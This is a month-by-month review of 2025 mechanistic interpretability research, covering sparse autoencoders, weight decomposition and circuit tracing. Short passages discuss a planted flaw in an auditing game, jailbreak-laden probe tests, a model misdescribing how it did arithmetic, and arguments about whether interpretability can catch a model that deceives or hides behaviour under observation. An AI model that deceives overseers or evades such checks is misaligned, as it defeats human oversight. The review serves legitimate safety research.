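# Mechanistic interpretability in 2025, month by month

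## January 2025: the field's open problems and a first decomposition of weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and data, but training sets the *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Nobody knows in advance what computations those weights will perform, so researchers try to work this out after training by examining the network's internals.

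Weights stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes with them, layer by layer, for one particular input, and a neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, called a *feature*, across many neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

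Researchers have two tools for working with directions. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that they train on activations from labelled examples, such as texts that do and don't mention baseball, to detect one property. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, while the network runs, to change what it does. For both, someone usually has to choose the concept beforehand.

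A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no such decision. It is a small second network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as two steps:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by its feature's direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

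$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0$$

The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a low count. Afterwards people, or more often language models, label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

By the end of 2024 the SAE was the field's main tool. Three papers from late January 2025 show how uneasy researchers had become about it:

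- Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a way to take apart a network's weights instead of its activations.
- Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what the field could not yet do. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the review that September.
- Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with much simpler methods and found them well behind.

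### What was wrong with sparse autoencoders

*Open Problems* has 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, MIT and many other organisations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views into one text on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. It includes a warning that no author necessarily agrees with all of it.

The review sorts the problems into three groups: methods and their foundations, applications, and socio-technical problems. The applications include monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning and predicting how it will act in new situations. The socio-technical problems cover the philosophical questions around the work and how technical results might feed into policy. On methods, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each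 part does, then test the guess. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, typically with a probe.

The review criticizes SAEs, which are used in the first step of reverse engineering, for reconstructing activations poorly. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but it takes more compute and tends to split features into ever finer ones. A dictionary large enough to have one feature per data point would explain nothing. Sparsity, which the loss rewards, may therefore be a poor proxy for how understandable the features are.

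The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. People had hoped SAEs would find a network's basic units, which should not depend on the SAE's training text. The review adds that SAEs take a lot of compute to train for every layer, assume that concepts lie along linear directions, do not explain why related features lie near one another, and do not extend easily to concepts spread over several layers.

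Better training might fix some of this, but SAEs would still face the further objection that they describe a network's activations rather than the mechanisms in its weights that produce them. An SAE describes the inputs and outputs of a step in the computation. Working out the step itself takes more analysis, which *Open Problems* calls laborious and often dependent on the dataset.

### Taking the weights apart

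Three of the five people who developed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) also co-wrote *Open Problems*, and APD is an attempt to answer that last objection. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and look for *parameter components*, which are sets of weights that add up to $\theta^*$, each meant to carry out one mechanism. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, possibly in weights spread over several layers. Changing those weights changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but deleting them should have no effect on any other input.

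The method trains a set of components that should together reproduce the network's weights (faithfulness). Only a few should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). Training starts with $C$ components, $P_1$ to $P_C$, each with an entry for every weight in the network, and repeats four steps.

1. **Match the weights.** The faithfulness loss is the squared gap between the real weights and the sum of the components, with $i$ running over all the weights:

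$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

2. **Estimate which components matter for this input.** Removing components in every possible combination would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight tells how fast that output changes as the weight changes. Multiplying each gradient by the component's share of that weight, and adding up, gives a rough estimate of what removing the component would do. For a network with $d$ outputs $f_o$, the attribution of component $c$ on input $x$ is

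$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

3. **Run the network on the top few.** APD keeps the $k$ components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the network with only those weights. Writing $s_c(x)=1$ for a component it keeps and 0 for the rest, and $D$ for a measure of distance between outputs, the minimality loss is

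$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\Big(f(x,\theta^*),\; f\big(x,\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big)$$

4. **Penalise complicated components.** The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. A rank-1 matrix reads one direction and writes one. Training cannot minimise rank directly, since rank jumps in whole numbers, so APD penalises the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of each active component's matrix in each layer $l$, raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 1:

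$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$. In the idealised version of the theory, $\alpha$ controls how finely the network is divided. At zero there is a single component, the original network, and at very high values every component has rank 1. The experiments select the top components over a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more components than others.

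A decomposition can add up to the right weights and give the right outputs without explaining the network, as a counterexample from the same paper shows. It uses a set of small expert networks that can each do one of the target's tasks but are unrelated to how the target works. One last component is defined as $\theta^*$ minus the sum of the experts. The components then add up to $\theta^*$ by construction, and a single expert suffices for any input, but the decomposition reveals nothing about how the target works. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing the unused components, partly or wholly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. APD never checks this condition in full. It relies on the gradient estimate, a first-order approximation that can fail badly where gradients become tiny.

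#### Five features in two dimensions

The clearest test is a toy model of superposition from earlier work at Anthropic. It receives five input features, squeezes them through two dimensions and tries to restore them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, and training tends to spread the five directions out like the corners of a pentagon. If each column has length 1, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. Switching on only the first feature then gives raw outputs of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, and a small negative bias $b$ removes the two values of 0.31. Superposition therefore works when features are rare, but gets noisy when several are active together.

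When only one feature is on, only its column of $W$ matters, so the natural mechanisms are five matrices, each holding one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and each has rank 1. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, cannot find these five matrices because it yields no more parts than the matrix's rank, which is at most 2 for $W$ because it has two rows.

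APD found all five. The cosine similarity between the true columns and the best-matching columns in the components averaged 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The component columns averaged 0.893 times the length of the true ones. Because the components still summed to $W$, the missing length must be in the other components, so each component contains small parts of the others' mechanisms. Braun and colleagues suspect this happens because the minimality and simplicity losses conflict. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 and the average length ratio was 0.935.

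The small case also worked only when the team computed attributions from the components' own network instead of the target network, a change that did not help in other settings.

#### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

In a harder test, which involved computation as well as storage, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to calculate $y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs, only a few of which were active at a time. They gave APD 130 components because some always go dead during training. It learned one component for each of the 100 functions, using largely the same neurons as the target network did.

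The team then deleted half the components at random. The error rose little if they spared those for the active inputs, but a lot if they deleted those too. But some components also held part of a second function, more often in a version that spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

The weak point turned out to be the network under study. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025), a project supervised by APD co-developer Stefan Heimersheim, showed that the network's 50 neurons were probably not computing 100 functions. In the original design, the inputs pass through a random embedding that lets a little of each input leak into the others' outputs, and the neurons had learned to use this leak. Without it, the trained network did no better than a naive one that computes 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When the team switched a network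 trained with the leak to clean data, its error immediately rose to the naive network's level or higher.

APD still matched the target's neurons, but this removes the best evidence that it can separate computations in superposition, because the target probably performed none. A July 2026 version of the model, with no leak and a loss based on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, does appear to share its neurons among all 100 functions, so APD can now be tested on computation in superposition.

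Every experiment in the APD paper used a toy model, and Braun and colleagues say the method is not suitable for larger ones. Each component can take as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. Results also depended on extensive tuning, and they say they cherry-picked the decomposition shown for a hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions.

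APD's main contribution in January was an argument that splitting a real mechanism into more pieces gains nothing when the components have to sum to a fixed set of weights. An SAE has no such constraint and can always become sparser by adding finer features. Whether the argument holds in a language model was a question for APD's successors, beginning later in the year with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which needed less compute.

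### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

*Open Problems* also criticizes researchers in the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and it sets a high bar for usefulness by asking for fair comparisons with other methods on tasks not chosen to favor the tool. AxBench is a comparison of that kind. Wu and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, used two layers each from the instruction-tuned versions of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, along with Gemma Scope, the SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the Gemma 2 family. For each of the four layers, they drew 500 concepts from the existing labels of the SAE's features. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the 72 that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the rest.

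In the detection task, a method had to determine whether a passage contained the concept. Some test passages were designed to mislead, such as by using a related word in a different sense. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method steered it toward the concept. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Half of the instructions were used to choose each method's steering strength, and the other half were used for testing.

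| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
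| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The table gives averages over the layers tested and leaves out a few weaker methods. Difference in means, a very simple method, takes the average activation on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as the direction. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Plain SAEs ranked ninth of twelve methods at detection and seventh of twelve at steering.

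A classifier that only counts words, and never looks inside the model, easily beat them at detection. The benchmark's machine-written examples seem to give away their concept through vocabulary, which would help such a classifier. Real text contains far fewer positive cases, so Wu and colleagues repeated the detection test with about 1% positives, and the ranking of methods hardly changed.

Methods that were good at detecting a concept were not necessarily good at steering a model to produce it. Linear probes, which DeepMind's researchers would compare with SAEs in March, ranked near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering. Using labelled data to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

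Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) addressed this gap in May in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argue that some features mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. They identify the features that affect output by amplifying each feature on a neutral prompt and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. Using only features that passed a strict threshold, they scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the larger Gemma model, where AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs and about 0.6 for LoRA.

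The filter explains only part of the gain, because their own set-up already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also discards the concepts whose features fail the threshold, so the higher averages no longer cover all 500. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the more common approach, choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with the wanted behaviour, is not the best way to steer.

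Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAE features' labels, which were generated automatically and tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas. A method could therefore fail because its label was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this in 2026 by labelling features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs in each forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

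That is a good result for features someone has already found and labelled well, but a weaker one for users who start with their own concept, because there may be no feature for it. Simpler labels also helped prompting, which still performed better.

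## February and March 2025: sparse autoencoders tested and circuits traced

AxBench had compared SAEs with simpler methods on machine-written examples. In February and March, other researchers made similar comparisons on harder tasks, and Anthropic used a method related to SAEs to trace circuits.

- February: Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets.
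- March: Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw.
- 26 March: Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team cut back its SAE research.
- 27 March: Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced Anthropic's method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

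### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and trained classifiers to predict the answer from the model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as when there are few examples or the labels are bad. A classifier can then pick up accidents of the training data, and one limited to a few meaningful SAE features might avoid that.

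To build an SAE probe, they passed the activations through the SAE's encoder and scored each feature $i$ by the gap between its average activity on the positive training examples, $\bar{z}_i^{+}$, and on the negative ones, $\bar{z}_i^{-}$:

$$d_i=\big|\bar{z}_i^{+}-\bar{z}_i^{-}\big|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest gaps and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on only those features. Five baselines used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

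If a method comes in many versions, one of them will score best on some datasets by luck. The team therefore asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Validation scores are unreliable when the labels are wrong or the test data differ in kind from the training data, so for those two conditions the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

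Some features were narrower than their labels suggested. One feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase in English with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test prompts because it did not activate on the French phrase.

SAEs did look useful for finding faults in datasets. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Judged by a majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the labels the team checked were wrong. Logistic regression could also flag mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on them.

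In October 2024, Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use the whole text.

All of these tasks came with labels, which an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model would not have. Anthropic's auditing game in March was closer to that situation. In an essay the following month, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that a red team had planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams had found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

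### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's team chose a task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user wants to do harm. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples, which mixed harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests were placed inside a jailbreak, text meant to get past a model's refusals. Other examples contained a harmful request but only asked a harmless question about it, such as how many words it had.

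Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent disguises absent from the training examples. The team expected a probe using only a few SAE features to perform better on these examples than a linear probe on all the activations, which could more easily learn misleading cues.

The linear probe scored 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features fit the training data and passed a test on similar data, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

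They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on data similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered for the task.

Smith and colleagues did find SAEs helpful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too, so the gap might have been smaller without the clean-up.

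The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for the short term, and would change direction more broadly in December. As reasons for the lower priority, it cited the probing result, AxBench, the February study and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The last two were not fully independent of the team's own work, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, had also worked on the February study, and Arthur Conmy, another co-author, had worked on the attempt to remove knowledge. The team stressed that it was not giving up on SAEs, which it still expected to help in exploring puzzling model behaviour, and that it could not tell which of their flaws were fixable. It also had doubts about transcoders, the tool that Anthropic would present the next day.

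Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the auditing game, objected in an exchange that he copied into the comments. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, so a failure was more evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of a problem with SAEs. Nanda replied that many results together had changed his view. He added that detecting harmful intent was a task people care about, and that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Conmy mostly agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

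Marks is right that sparse probes are a doubtful test of SAEs, and the DeepMind team itself was no longer sure that an ideal SAE should do better on it. The probes on reconstructions avoid this problem because they could use everything the SAE preserved, not just a few features. They still did worse, so the SAEs caused at least part of the poor performance.

### Comparing trained features with random ones

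The positive evidence for SAEs has since weakened. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

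Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Test on real activations | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
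| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Features that had to stay close to their starting directions could still learn, because the rule only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A feature of length 1 could therefore gain a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. When the directions were fixed, the SAEs explained only 58% of the variance and were clearly worse at editing. But they could still match ordinary SAEs on probing, probably because some of the tens of thousands of features in a dictionary will match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

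### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic's researchers wanted to explain how a language model arrives at a particular output. Each token has a running list of activations, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

An SAE does not show what an MLP block does, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which reads the stream at one layer and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and later ones:

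$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

The encoder turns the stream $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into feature activities $a^\ell$, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones contribute. A single feature can therefore stand in for a pattern that the model repeats over many layers, which makes the resulting diagrams much shorter. Training minimises

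$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the real outputs $y^\ell$. The second penalises active features, and roughly counts them because tanh levels off at 1. The numbers $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of this penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

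Replacing all the MLP outputs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer research model, the version with 10 million features matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Because errors build up from layer to layer, the team makes two corrections for each prompt it studies. It freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the normalisation scaling factors at their values in the original model. It also adds back the difference between each real MLP output and the prediction, as an *error node* that nobody can interpret. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but the corrected version may still compute it differently.

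With these parts fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the input to a feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activity times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

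The source adds the decoder vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ to the stream at layer $\ell$, scaled by its activity. The matrix $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry this vector to the target's layer and token. The encoder vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction that activates the target. If a source has activity 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the target's input. The target activates if its incoming edges sum to more than its threshold.

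Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. It takes the size of every edge, ignoring the sign, and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix $M$, the powers of $M$ cover longer and longer paths, and

$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along all paths. Keeping the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output leaves about a tenth of them. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

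The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the team suppresses a group of features in that model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and checks whether later features and the output change as predicted. With attention frozen, a change one edge away is close to guaranteed, so the useful evidence comes from effects further along. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers downstream.

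### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first have worked out that the state is Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas step.

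Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

For a stronger test, they built the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features where the Texas ones had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so this is hard to explain unless the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

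They also found evidence that the model plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

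For the sum 36+59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the carry-the-one method taught in school.

### Where tracing falls short

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

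The most serious gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. They say the graphs are essentially useless in such cases.

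Error nodes can hide parts of a model's computation. In one prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

The shorter paths can also hide interactions that may be part of how the original model works. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, so the interaction was no longer visible.

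Testing circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already understand gives a more independent check. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a later year. Other researchers had already found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

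Goodfire's transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, and the graph led to features that promote larger numbers. Another feature it led to promotes even numbers after odd years and responds to pairs of opposites such as "pros and cons". Overall, the result was less clean than the known mechanism. Some of the most influential features had nearly the same effect whatever the starting year, so one of them could promote 62 after 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

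## April to August 2025: a 2027 goal, cheaper weight decomposition and persona research

In April, Anthropic's CEO said he wanted interpretability to catch most problems in AI models by 2027, and critics replied that it would not become that reliable. Over the next few months, researchers found a way to decompose model weights with less compute and located directions in models' activations that control traits such as malice and flattery.

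- 17 April: Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others.
- April: Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argued that the field was in a race with AI itself.
- 29 May: Anthropic released a free library for circuit tracing. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers can use it to build attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then change the features' values and see how the output responds.
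- June: Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a successor to APD, the January method for decomposing weights.
- 18 June: OpenAI published work by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, on why narrow training can make a model broadly malicious.
- Late July: Anthropic's fellows programme completed a paper on directions for character traits, which the company announced on 1 August in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025).

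### The 2027 goal and its critics

Amodei argues that because developers do not design a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot predict whether it will deceive people or seek power. Its behaviour is weak evidence, since a deceptive model would behave well under observation. Examining those mechanisms might settle the question, and might also let developers block whole classes of jailbreak instead of discovering them one by one.

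In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, he said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, meaning a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, even in very advanced models. He worried that this might come too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027.

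He therefore asked other companies and academics to work more on the field. He opposed laws mandating such check-ups, because nobody yet knew what a law should require, but wanted companies to disclose how they test their models. He also argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

Much of Amodei's optimism came from the circuit-tracing results and the auditing game. But Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

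Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that interpretability would not reliably find deception, though he had once believed it would. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda thought this held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also make errors and handle superposition poorly. He expected neither approach to be highly reliable against an AI far smarter than people, barring a breakthrough, perhaps one made by AI systems doing research.

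He proposed combining imperfect safeguards instead. Developers could read a model's written reasoning, question several copies of it separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt it to misbehave. Interpretability would add evidence with different errors from the other methods. Nanda's position conflicts less with the 2027 goal than it may seem, because detecting *most* problems is a lower standard than the one he doubted anyone could meet, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

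In May, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott criticised the mechanistic approach. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to a few mechanisms that people can understand. In their view, years of work had produced little of practical use. They recommended a top-down approach that studies the patterns of activity representing whole concepts rather than the network's small parts.

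That summer, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition continued the search for a model's small parts, while Anthropic's research on persona vectors started from whole character traits.

### A cheaper way to take weights apart

APD had been limited to toy models for three reasons. It used too much memory, its gradient estimates of which components mattered were unreliable, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components should be active, a number that strongly affected the results.

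Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix $W^l$ into $C$ rank-1 matrices, called *subcomponents*:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

The vector $V_c^l$ is the direction that a subcomponent reads from the activations, and $U_c^l$ is the direction it writes. For a matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns, the two vectors contain 1,050 numbers in total, while a full matrix contains 50,000. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can still separate mechanisms in superposition. If a mechanism has a rank above one or spans several layers, researchers have to group its subcomponents afterwards.

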